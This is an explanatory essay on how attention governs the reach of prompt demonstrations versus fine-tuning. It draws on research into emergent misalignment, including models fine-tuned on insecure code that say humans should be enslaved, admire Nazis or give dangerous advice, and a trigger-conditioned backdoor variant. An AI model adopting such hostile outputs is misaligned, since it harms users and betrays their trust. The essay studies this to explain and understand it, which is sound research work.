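# Does attention limit how far examples in a prompt reach?

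## How prompt examples and weight changes reach a new question

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text that a user or developer supplies. A developer can change the model's behaviour through either one. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. In-context learning changes the model's behaviour through text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Usually the developer puts some worked examples, each a question with its answer, before the new question. These examples are called demonstrations, and the new question is called the query.

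The same examples can have quite different effects in a prompt and in a training set. In early 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it give hostile answers about unrelated things, while demonstrations of the same behaviour in a prompt had no such effect. One explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which earlier text in a prompt affects later text. Attention draws mostly on relevant text, so demonstrations about money should have little effect on the answer to a question about loneliness. Training changes the weights, which are used in every computation, whatever the question. Judging this explanation requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

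### One forward pass

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen examples of risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of them, in which a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the answer recommends cryptocurrencies instead. The prompt ends with a question from someone who has moved to a new city and feels lonely.

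A tokenizer first cuts all this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model represents the token at each position in the sequence as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Its width is the same at every layer, and in Qwen-14B it is 5,120 numbers, according to Soligo (2025). After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input text to prediction is called a forward pass. A 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes, with each new token added to the text before the next pass.

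A layer has two parts, a feed-forward block and attention. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It transforms the vector at that position and adds the result back there. Attention consists of several heads running in parallel (32 per layer in the open model Qwen3-8B), and each head moves information from one position's residual stream into another's.

It does so in a few steps. At every position the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query in the sense of the user's question. The clash of names is unlucky but standard.) To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query vector at $t$ with the key vector at each position up to $t$, which gives one score per position. The softmax function then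 turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, so a position's key governs how much its value vector contributes. The head then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$.

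The sum runs only over positions up to $t$, a rule called causal masking, so no position receives anything from later text. The lonely person's question comes after the savings-account demonstration, so the model computes the demonstration's keys and values with no information about loneliness. They would be the same if the question were about pensions. Any selection by relevance therefore has to happen through the query vectors at the positions of the question and the answer.

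The weights that a head gives to all the demonstration tokens, added together, make up its demonstration share, a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The head's average then splits in two:

$$s\,\bar{v}_{\text{demonstrations}} + (1-s)\,\bar{v}_{\text{everything else}}$$

In an invented example, the demonstrations run to 1,600 tokens and the query to 40. If every token gets the same score, the demonstration share is about 0.98, because the demonstrations are so much longer. If each demonstration token scores 5 points lower than each query token (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$), the share falls to about 0.21. At 8 points lower it is about 0.013. Softmax can make the share of irrelevant text very small but never zero, and at fixed scores the share grows with the length of that text.

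### Why demonstrations have no other way in

Imagine switching off every attention link from later positions to the demonstrations, in all heads and all layers. The feed-forward blocks at the query's positions work only on the vectors already there. The weights are the same with or without the demonstrations. The remaining attention links mix the query's tokens only with one another. Nothing is left through which the cryptocurrency advice could make a difference. (One pedantic exception: the demonstrations push the query to later positions, and in a model that encodes absolute position their length could matter slightly. Their content could not.)

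Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved a precise version of this and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They wanted to know which inputs of a computer program a language model's output actually depends on. For a single head, they worked out how much a small change in the (normalized) residual stream $x_s$ at an earlier position $s$ alters the head's output $o_t$ at position $t$:

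$$\delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\,W_O\big(\delta v_s + \delta z_{ts}\,(v_s - \bar{o}_t)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ marks a small change, $z_{ts}$ is the score $q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}$ that goes into the softmax, and $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. The first term in the brackets is the effect of a changed value. The second is the effect of a changed key, which alters the score and so shifts the attention weights. Both terms carry the factor $a_{ts}$, so a small change at a position with no attention weight doesn't affect $\bar{o}_t$. Xu and colleagues extended this result through the layers, showing that the sensitivity is zero whenever no chain of attention links leads from $s$ to $t$.

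The financial advice in a demonstration can influence the answer directly, or indirectly through a later demonstration or the opening words of the query. Once the model has written the first reckless word of an answer, that word can also influence later ones. Xu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input. Measuring only the attention between the answer and the demonstrations will therefore miss some of the remaining effect.

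A small attention weight is also weaker evidence than it seems that an input has little effect on the output. Xu and colleagues constructed a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, yet replacing that input with a different one flips the output, because the new input gets a larger weight. That case is contrived, and inputs that affected the output of Qwen3-8B did get noticeable weight. Each of 11,746 such inputs received a weight of at least 0.01 from at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads, and the median input received that much from over 1,000 of them. A large weight can also mislead, since a head can put nearly all its weight on a position and still pass on nothing if multiplying the content there by $W_V$ and then $W_O$ gives zero. Demonstration share is therefore a poor measure of how much information from the examples reaches the new question, even though it measures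 how much attention they get.

This account applies to standard transformers. Some newer hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary forward from token to token. In those models, information from the demonstrations can reach the new question through that summary as well as through attention.

### What a change of weights does

Fine-tuning on the same sixteen examples (in practice it would be thousands) adjusts some or all of the matrices that produce query, key and value vectors and those in the feed-forward blocks. The developer can then discard the examples. When the question about loneliness arrives on its own, its tokens pass through the changed matrices. Where a layer used to multiply a vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, it now multiplies $x$ by $W + \Delta$, so the result differs by $\Delta x$. Because the training examples are not in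 the prompt, they do not compete with the question's tokens for attention.

The architecture guarantees that the model uses the changed matrix on every question, but not that the answer changes. $\Delta x$ might be close to zero for the vectors that a question about loneliness produces, or a later layer might cancel it. How much the change affects the answer to a given question has to be measured.

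### The result that raised the question

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions. In each training example, a novice asks for simple Python code and gets code with an undisclosed security hole. When later asked for things like three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model sometimes said that humans should be enslaved, expressed admiration for Nazis, or gave dangerous advice without a warning. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

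Evans (2025), in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, described the team's controls. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for, giving a reason, produced basically none either, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, trained to go along with harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, so it had learned something other than general compliance.

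The team named the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the term strictly. Fine-tuning must cause the effect, the prompts and the bad content must both fall outside the training domain, and loss of competence alone does not count. Researchers who work with demonstrations use the term more broadly, for harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions after exposure to narrow examples of bad behaviour, in training or in a prompt. Comparing fine-tuning with prompting requires the broader definition.

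Betley and colleagues also tried demonstrations, and reported that they were "unable to reproduce EM using in-context learning". Afonin and colleagues report that the attempt used up to 256 insecure-code examples in GPT-4o's prompt.

The contrast is striking, but the two cases are not closely matched. The strongly misaligned models had trained on 6,000 examples. The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment, so 256 demonstrations may have been too few, whether or not attention limits their reach. Insecure code may also be a poor choice of material. Afonin and colleagues later gave 64 insecure-code demonstrations to four Gemini and Qwen models and again saw no effect. Other kinds of demonstrations did work in their experiments, in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*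 (Berczi, Kim and colleagues).

### The explanation in four claims

Nobody seems to have published the attention-based explanation as a whole. It is an inference from mechanisms that are familiar one by one, and it is easier to assess in pieces:

1. Attention is the only route by which demonstrations affect the computation at later positions.
2. Attention weights follow topical relevance, so demonstrations on a distant topic get little weight.
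3. Weight changes act on every question regardless of its topic.
4. This difference is the reason why narrow training spreads further than narrow demonstrations.

Only the claim about the route follows from the architecture. The other three are empirical, and any of them could be false in an ordinary transformer.

Relevance gating, as the term is used here, is the proposal that attention lets a demonstration affect a query only to the extent that the model treats the two as related. The softmax formula uses a dot product of two learned vectors and has no separate term for topic, so training determines what makes that product large. In many heads, as Xu and colleagues note, the first position in the text receives a lot of attention whatever it contains. Other heads might match on format. In the prompts that Afonin and colleagues used, every demonstration had the same two headings, one for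 the question and one for the answer, and so did the query. By that measure, the savings-account demonstration and the question about loneliness are very closely related. Texts that the model treats as related may not be on the same topic, and relevance gating explains the early contrast only if they usually are.

Some of the evidence against the claim that weight changes act regardless of topic comes from the original experiments. Evans reported that the fine-tuned models were more misaligned when the question came in a format resembling the coding prompts from training. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the misalignment then appeared only with the trigger. Betley and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. After fine-tuning on insecure code, these gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the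 prompt labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and under 6% when it labelled them as two users. The same weights were used in every forward pass in both conditions, yet changing the labels made about a tenfold difference.

None of those conditions concerns topic, though, so a weaker version of the claim could still hold. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, offers some support for one. It studied how far fine-tuning on a few examples alters a model's output on other inputs, in linear models and simple non-linear ones. Overlap in the directions of weight space predicted the size of the effect, while distance between the training inputs and the other inputs did not. Overlap here means, roughly, that the training examples push on weights that the other outputs also depend on. The experiments did not cover large language models, but if the same holds there,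 a distant topic does not in itself protect a question from the effects of fine-tuning, whereas low overlap does. Researchers can also bypass training and add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, directly to a model's internal activations.

The claim that narrow training spreads further because of this difference in routes could be false even if the earlier claims are true. Suppose demonstrations about money get almost no weight when the query is about loneliness, and the fine-tuned matrices do alter the computation. That would explain why the fine-tuned model's answer changes, but not why it changes in that particular way. It would not explain, for example, why a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts expressing admiration for Nazis rather than replying to everything with code or becoming slightly less fluent.

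Other accounts address the direction without mentioning attention. In Evans's view, a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice limited to code would be enough to fit the training data, but no training example discourages malice elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour by itself, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. The same paper cites a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to be wary of explanations that seem obvious afterwards. Domingues and colleagues identify three families of explanation, based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process. Each rests on a different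 mix of data, models and training setups, so nobody can yet test them against one another, and Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open.

Training does not always spread further than demonstrations. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes experiments in which models got the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then faced questions that required them to generalize from it. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. Training could still carry a bad habit further into unrelated questions than demonstrations do, since that is different from drawing inferences from new facts. But an explanation in which demonstrations always generalize narrowly would conflict with these experiments.

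The attention-based explanation at least makes predictions that the others don't. As the topical distance between the query and the demonstrations grows, the demonstrations should have less effect, and their demonstration share should fall. Fine-tuning on the same examples should lose much less of its effect.

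## The case that attention admits only relevant examples

Relevance gating requires attention to give demonstrations a lot of weight when they are relevant to the query and almost none when they aren't. The softmax formula allows this, but it also allows quite different behaviour, and the demonstration share of a single head shows why.

### What the demonstration share depends on

Take one head at position $t$, somewhere in the query or the answer, and write $z_i = q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ for the score of token $i$. Let $Z_{\text{demo}}$ be the sum of $\exp(z_i)$ over the demonstration tokens, and $Z_{\text{rest}}$ the same sum over all the other tokens up to $t$. Before the multiplication by $W_O$, the head's output is

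$$o = \frac{\sum_{\text{demo}} e^{z_i} v_i + \sum_{\text{rest}} e^{z_i} v_i}{Z_{\text{demo}} + Z_{\text{rest}}}$$

Multiplying and dividing each sum by its own $Z$ gives

$$o = (1-s)\,o_{\text{rest}} + s\,o_{\text{demo}}, \qquad s = \frac{Z_{\text{demo}}}{Z_{\text{demo}} + Z_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $o_{\text{demo}}$ is the average that the head would compute if the demonstrations were the only text, and $o_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over everything else. Subtracting $o_{\text{rest}}$ from both sides gives $o - o_{\text{rest}} = s\,(o_{\text{demo}} - o_{\text{rest}})$. The demonstrations therefore move the output a fraction $s$ of the way from $o_{\text{rest}}$ to $o_{\text{demo}}$.

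The share depends on the query because every score contains $q_t$. The same savings-account example could get a share of 0.6 when the question is about pensions and 0.02 when it is about loneliness. The query also affects $o_{\text{demo}}$, since it determines which demonstrations count most in that average. Even if all sixteen examples are irrelevant, the least irrelevant can get most of their combined share.

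A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token scores well. Often most of the weight goes to the first token in the text, whose value vector contributes little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the more weight it receives, the less is left for the demonstrations.

Suppose a prompt has a sink that scores 2 and four query tokens that score 1 each. Then $Z_{\text{rest}} = e^2 + 4e \approx 18.3$. The shares for various invented demonstrations are as follows.

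| Demonstration tokens | Score of each | Score of the sink | $Z_{\text{demo}}$ | Demonstration share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 80.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 256 | −1 | 2 | 94.2 | 0.84 |
| 256 | −1 | 6 | 94.2 | 0.19 |

Four demonstration tokens get most of the weight when they match the query and very little when they don't, just as relevance gating proposes. But 256 tokens that match equally badly get a share of 0.84, slightly more than the four good ones. If $n$ demonstration tokens all score $z$, then

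$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = z + \ln n - \ln Z_{\text{rest}}$$

Going from 4 tokens to 256 therefore has the same effect as adding $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$ points to the score, which more than makes up for the 4 points lost through irrelevance. Attention gives weakly relevant tokens less weight but doesn't exclude them, so enough of them can make up for their low scores.

A stronger sink lowers the share again, as the case with a sink scoring 6 shows, and lower scores for the demonstrations would do the same. To hold 1,600 demonstration tokens (roughly sixteen examples) to 5% against the original sink, each would have to score about −7.4. Training could well produce scores that low, but it would have to do so for nearly every demonstration token, because a handful of exceptions is enough to raise the share above 5%.

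*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the prompt is long enough, a transformer with fixed weights that gives a certain answer to one query gives that answer nearly the same probability for any other query of the same length with the same last token. Intuitively, a fixed model can only produce attention scores within some range, so a few query tokens cannot outweigh an unlimited number of others. However, the theorem gives no figure for any real model, and the prompt length it requires grows faster than the length of the answer, so ordinary prompts may never get near it.

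Yu and colleagues also found that a short prompt has little effect on the average loss over a long answer, because the answer's own tokens take up more of the attention weight as it grows. This result concerns the probability of one fixed text with and without the prompt. A model writing its own answer may start differently because of the demonstrations and then continue from that start. Even so, when a few short demonstrations fail to change an answer, the reason may be that there are too few of them rather than that their topic is irrelevant.

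### Attention as kernel regression

The weighted average that a head computes is older than transformers. Suppose someone wants to estimate the temperature at a farm that has no thermometer. A sensible method is to average the readings from weather stations and count the nearby ones more. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each published a formula for doing this:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

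Here $x$ is the farm's location, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the location and reading of station $i$, and $K$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If the kernel is $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$ and value vectors replace the readings, the formula is algebraically identical to attention with a single head, as *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) sets out.

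*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that the kernel is a bell curve when the query and key vectors all have length 1. In that case $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k - q\rVert^2 = 1 - k \cdot q$, so the weight falls as the distance between key and query grows. The width of the curve, which statisticians call the bandwidth, is the square root of the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores). A bell curve never reaches zero, but some other classical kernels do, and they lead to forms of attention that could completely exclude an irrelevant demonstration from a head.

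The best theoretical argument for relevance gating is probably that every attention head performs a form of kernel regression, which uses nearby examples and mostly ignores distant ones. It is less clear what counts as "nearby" in attention. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) point out in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that attention uses one learned map for queries and another for keys. The same text therefore has different representations as a query and as a key, so the attention weights don't measure distance in a single space, and a piece of text may not even be the best match for itself.

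Training also shapes attention's similarity measure, whereas ordinary kernel regression uses geometric distance. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, applied this idea to statistics. They fitted a separate model for each new data point and weighted the training rows by similarity, but counted two rows as similar only if they shared features that helped to predict the outcome. Two rows could therefore count as similar even if they differed in almost every other respect. The method beat the lasso, a standard form of linear regression, on 11 of 12 datasets.

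The same may be true of text. A demonstration about savings accounts is far from a question about loneliness for a head that helps predict facts, but the two could be close for a head that helps predict how careful the next sentence will be, since both come from someone asking for advice.

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to in-context learning as a whole. They assumed that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes driven by an unseen state), with one starting state for each task. Under that assumption, as the number of demonstrations grows, the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel-weighted average of their labels, apart from an error that depends on how much the task differs from the pretraining text. They also reproduced most of one language model's predictions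 from its attention weights.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some behavior unexplained. The order of the demonstrations affects real models, but a weighted average is the same in any order. Models also cope surprisingly well with demonstrations whose labels are random. An average of random labels ought to be useless, so the demonstrations must contribute more than their labels in such cases.

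### How training sets the width of the window

How fast the weights should fall with distance depends on what is being measured. Temperature changes slowly from place to place, so averaging over a wide area cancels out the errors of individual thermometers. Rain from a thunderstorm can stop within a mile, so only the nearest gauge is much use.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, proved that pretraining teaches a softmax head to make this trade-off. In their setting, each training prompt contains $n$ points with noisy values of an unknown function, and the head must predict the function's value at one more point. The function changes from prompt to prompt. The head's prediction is

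$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i^\top M x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top M x}}$$

where $M$ combines the query and key matrices. A larger $M$ gives a narrower attention window, meaning the region around the new point whose labels get appreciable weight.

The best size of $M$ depends on $\Lambda = nL^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $L$ is the largest slope the functions can have (their Lipschitz constant). For one family of bent-line functions in $d$ dimensions, the best size lies between $\Lambda^{\beta}$ and $\Lambda^{2\beta}$, up to constant factors, with $\beta = 1/(d+2)$. Steeper functions, less noisy labels and more examples all narrow the window, but not by much. In five dimensions, making the functions ten times steeper multiplies the lower bound by 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7.

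Pretraining fixes the width of a head's attention window, and a head with the wrong width does badly on new tasks. Collins and colleagues trained one head on straight-line functions, and it could then predict cosine functions of the same steepness. Heads trained on cosines ten times too steep or too shallow failed, even though their training used the right kind of function.

Two further results concern topical distance. If all the functions in pretraining are constant, the best window is infinitely wide, and the head should average all the labels equally. If the functions depend on only some directions in the input space, the best $M$ ignores the others (the proof covers linear functions, with either no noise or only two examples). In the weather case, if temperature depended only on altitude, a station at the same altitude would count as close even if it were on the far side of the country.

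This theory gives a reason why training would produce relevance gating, and it suggests where gating would be missing. Facts change with the subject, so a head that carries facts needs a narrow window. An author's manner changes much less. Someone who is rude or careless about money is usually rude or careless about other things in the same document, so manner is close to a constant function of topic, and the best window for a constant function has no limit. If some heads in language models carry facts and others carry manner, the facts in a demonstration would affect only answers on nearby subjects, while its recklessness could also affect answers on distant ones. This is an extrapolation, because Collins and colleagues studied regression with a single attention layer. They note that several layers are harder to analyse because each layer changes the inputs to the next.

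*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the theory to classification, where softmax attention carries out one step of a kernel-based learning procedure and learns the kernel's width during training. Softmax attention also adapts the size of that step to the prompt, but in the experiments this adaptation helped little when the width was fixed at a poor value.

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyzed how a single trained head handles inputs unlike those in its training. The training inputs were $K$ feature vectors at right angles to one another. The head learned to give high scores to demonstrations with the same feature as the query and low scores to the rest. When the inputs were instead new features at right angles to all the old ones, every demonstration scored zero, whether or not it matched the query. With ten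 features, the matching one therefore gets a tenth of the weight, and the prediction is no better than a random guess.

A gate of this kind stops discriminating on unfamiliar material, but it doesn't close. In a full prompt, equal scores would give the demonstrations a share of attention proportional to their length, which for a long set of examples is nearly all of it. So a very large topical distance could in principle let more of a demonstration through than a moderate one. Deng and colleagues also traced how further training on the new features changes the head. Its scores for correct matches among the old features kept rising, while interference from wrong matches could rise or fall. Fine-tuning can therefore change the gate as well as the rest of the computation.

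### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the induction head, a mechanism for matching. It completes a pattern that has already occurred in the text, and it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

Suppose a demonstration recommends an invented cryptocurrency called Zelo Gold, and the word "Zelo" appears again much later in the text. In the demonstration, the earlier head at the position of "Gold" gives nearly all its weight to the token just before it and writes a record into the residual stream at "Gold" that the previous token was "Zelo". In a later layer, the induction head computes a key for "Gold" from that record and a query from the new "Zelo". The query matches the key, so their dot product is large and most of the weight goes to "Gold". The value vector at "Gold" carries the identity of the word, and $W_O$ writes it into the residual stream at the new "Zelo"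 in a form that makes "Gold" more likely as the next token.

If the query never mentions Zelo, the induction head gives the demonstration almost no weight, which is a very strict form of relevance gating. But the head matches tokens rather than topics, so a query about loneliness that ends with the heading "Answer:" matches the same heading in all sixteen financial demonstrations. The head then puts its weight on the first word of each demonstrated answer. If those answers all begin with "Absolutely", the head makes "Absolutely" a more likely start to the advice for the lonely person.

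Under the share formula, a few high-scoring tokens can give the demonstrations most of a head's attention. If the 1,600 demonstration tokens score −7.4 each, their combined share is 5%. If one token in each of the sixteen demonstrations instead scores 1, the same as a query token, the share rises to 71%. A head could therefore give almost no attention to the financial content and still attend heavily to the layout.

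In that case, the layer determines what information attention passes on. In the first layer, the value vector at such a token carries little more than the word itself. In later layers, it can carry information that earlier layers have gathered from the rest of the demonstration and from the demonstrations before it.

### What a prefix cannot change

Another argument for limited reach concerns the kind of change that text at the front of a prompt can make. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefixes in general, including ordinary prompts and prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a set of vectors placed before the input at every layer. Any prompt corresponds to some prefix of this kind, so any limit on what these prefixes can do also applies to demonstrations.

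Their central result follows from the same algebra as the demonstration share. A prefix adds terms to the denominator of the softmax and leaves the other scores as they were. Each weight on the remaining text therefore shrinks by the same factor:

$$a'_{ti} = (1-s)\,a_{ti}$$

If one word of the question gets three times as much attention weight as another without a prefix, it still does with one. With a prefix made of a single vector $p$, the head's output becomes $(1-s)\,o_{\text{rest}} + s\,W_V p$, where $s$ is the attention weight on $p$ and $o_{\text{rest}}$ is the output without the prefix. The prefix moves the output towards the fixed vector $W_V p$, and the question can affect only how far. A prefix of $m$ vectors can move the output in at most $m$ independent directions. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

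Petrov and colleagues illustrated this with very small transformers. One, with a single attention head, had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning scored 0% on the same task, because the head still gave most weight to the smallest numbers first. A second model had learned both kinds of sorting and two kinds of addition, but its inputs did not indicate which task to perform. A one-vector prefix could select any of the four tasks with at least 90% accuracy.

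Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model that knew the same four tasks learned to sort the digits and then add one to each (93% accuracy), but it could not learn to replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurred (1%). A four-layer model learned this counting task with 92% accuracy from a small weight update with as many trainable parameters as a prefix, so the number of parameters wasn't the obstacle. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from Bayesian theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In their account, a prompt supplies evidence to a pretrained predictor, and some targets can't be reached without changing its weights.

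The theorem gives little support to relevance gating, because it limits what demonstrations can teach but barely constrains where their effect shows up. A model trained on the internet can already give reckless advice, and if a push in some direction selects reckless answers, nothing in the theorem confines them to questions about money. If anything, a fixed direction that applies to every input resembles a general change of manner. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes behave rather like this, with attention spread across the prefix positions in nearly the same proportions whatever the input. However, those prefixes were optimized in a way that rewarded attracting attention, unlike demonstrations written in ordinary language.

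The theorem about relative weights also holds only within one layer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, objected that in deep models prefixes do change the pattern of attention over the remaining text. They removed the prefix positions from the final layer's attention weights, rescaled the rest, and found a clearly different pattern from the original model's. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one example in each of two datasets. They also compared internal vectors in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B with and without a prefix, on a similarity scale where 1 means no difference. The similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.82 to 0.80 as the prefix grew from 16 to 32 to 64 vectors. Longer prefixes therefore changed these vectors more, but the comparison measures attention only indirectly.

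Wang and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of prefix-tuning to competition inside the softmax. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes too much weight from the input, while a short one has too little effect. They replace the prefix with a trained term outside the softmax, which still depends on the query vector but no longer competes for weight. With LLaMA2-7B-Chat, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 45.2% at labelling emotions and from 21.3% to 71.2% on questions about dates. The new term is also more flexible than a prefix, which probably explains some of the improvement. Still, the results fit the idea that the effect of anything placed in the prompt is limited by its share of the attention.

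### How effects build up over layers

The disagreement about attention patterns is smaller than it looks, because Petrov and colleagues had themselves worked out what happens in the next layer. For simplicity they left out the feed-forward blocks and the running total in the residual stream. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix, $\alpha_i$ the share of weight that position $i$ gives to the prefix, and $\mu = W_V p$ the fixed vector. With the prefix, the output is $\alpha_i\mu + (1-\alpha_i)t_i$. Writing $H$ for the second layer's combined query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ in that layer is proportional to

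$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The final term is the old score, somewhat reduced. The term containing $\mu^\top H t_j$ varies with $j$, so it raises the scores of some words in the question and lowers the scores of others. After several financial demonstrations, "new city" might receive attention weight that would otherwise have gone to "lonely". The first layer can't rearrange attention within the question, but it can cause the second layer to do so.

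Small shares can also add up, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose that one head in each of 36 layers gives the demonstrations a share of 0.02, and that a full share would shift the residual stream by one unit. If all the shifts point the same way, the total is 0.72 units. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the total is about 0.12. A consistent feature of the demonstrations, such as the same bad attitude in every answer, seems more likely to produce shifts in the same direction than unrelated facts about savings accounts are.

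A low attention share in one layer doesn't guarantee a low share in the next, because query vectors in later layers come from a residual stream that the demonstrations have already altered. In the worked example, four poorly matched tokens scoring −1 had a share of 0.07. If an early shift raises their scores by 2 points in a later layer, their share becomes 0.37. A shift in the other direction would reduce their share further, so depth doesn't automatically favour wide reach.

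Tokens in each demonstration can also attend to earlier demonstrations, so a token near the end of the examples, perhaps a heading or a line break, can hold information about what they all have in common before the query begins. A query position then needs to match only that token, whose key doesn't have to relate to money. Task vectors, the internal activations that carry a demonstrated task from one prompt to another, suggest that models do form such summaries.

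Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, traced this kind of influence through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it labeled online comments. They compared an optimized written instruction, trained vectors at the input, and trained vectors at every layer. Blocking attention to any of these removed its benefit, which is consistent with the claim that they can influence the model only through attention. The effect of the vectors at every layer tended to appear earliest. The instruction and the input vectors acted mostly in later layers, and the influence of the input vectors reached those layers through the representations of the comment itself.

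In their controls, meaningless padding of the same length also shifted the model's internal vectors and made performance worse, so a shift by itself doesn't show that an example helped. A demonstration could likewise take up attention and disturb the computation without leading the model to adopt the behaviour it demonstrates.

Aleksandrov and colleagues then tested whether the useful part of the change was the same for every comment. Adding the average shift once to the unadapted model worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length. Transferring each comment's own shift at a late layer was far more effective, closing between 83% and 92% of the gap in next-token predictions between the instruction and the trained vectors. So a change that starts in a fixed direction in one layer can become specific to the question by the time it affects the answer. Labelling is a demanding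 test because no single shift could supply the different labels that different comments need. For a reckless or hostile tone, one shift might be enough for every question.

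## Evidence from choosing and retrieving examples

Theory can't settle how strictly attention selects relevant demonstrations, because that depends on what a model learned in training. Most of the experimental evidence comes from researchers who had thousands of worked examples, room in the prompt for only some of them, and no rule for choosing. If demonstrations that resemble the query raise accuracy more than others do, that is some support for relevance gating, but limited support, because a demonstration can get a lot of attention without changing the answer, or change the answer without improving it.

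### Attention, influence and accuracy

Researchers can read attention weights directly from a forward pass. To measure causal influence they have to change something, usually by deleting a demonstration and running the model again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula for the influence of one piece of context $c_i$:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus c_i, X)$$

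Here $C$ is the whole context, $X$ is the query and $Y$ is the model's answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the demonstration and 0.3 without it, the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A negative score means the demonstration made the answer less likely.

Deleting one item at a time can miss the influence of items that are alike. If any fifteen of the sixteen examples of reckless financial advice would have the same effect as all sixteen, each one scores about zero, even if deleting the whole set would change the answer completely.

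A gain in accuracy also differs from influence, because measuring it requires a correct answer. A demonstration that leads the model to a wrong answer has a lot of influence but lowers accuracy.

Attention weights do carry information about influence, but using it requires knowing which heads to look at. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) compared attention weights with the effects of deleting random sets of tokens. Averaging the weights over all heads and layers could give quite inaccurate estimates of influence. With a learned coefficient for each head, the same weights predicted influence about as well as methods that run new deletions for every answer.

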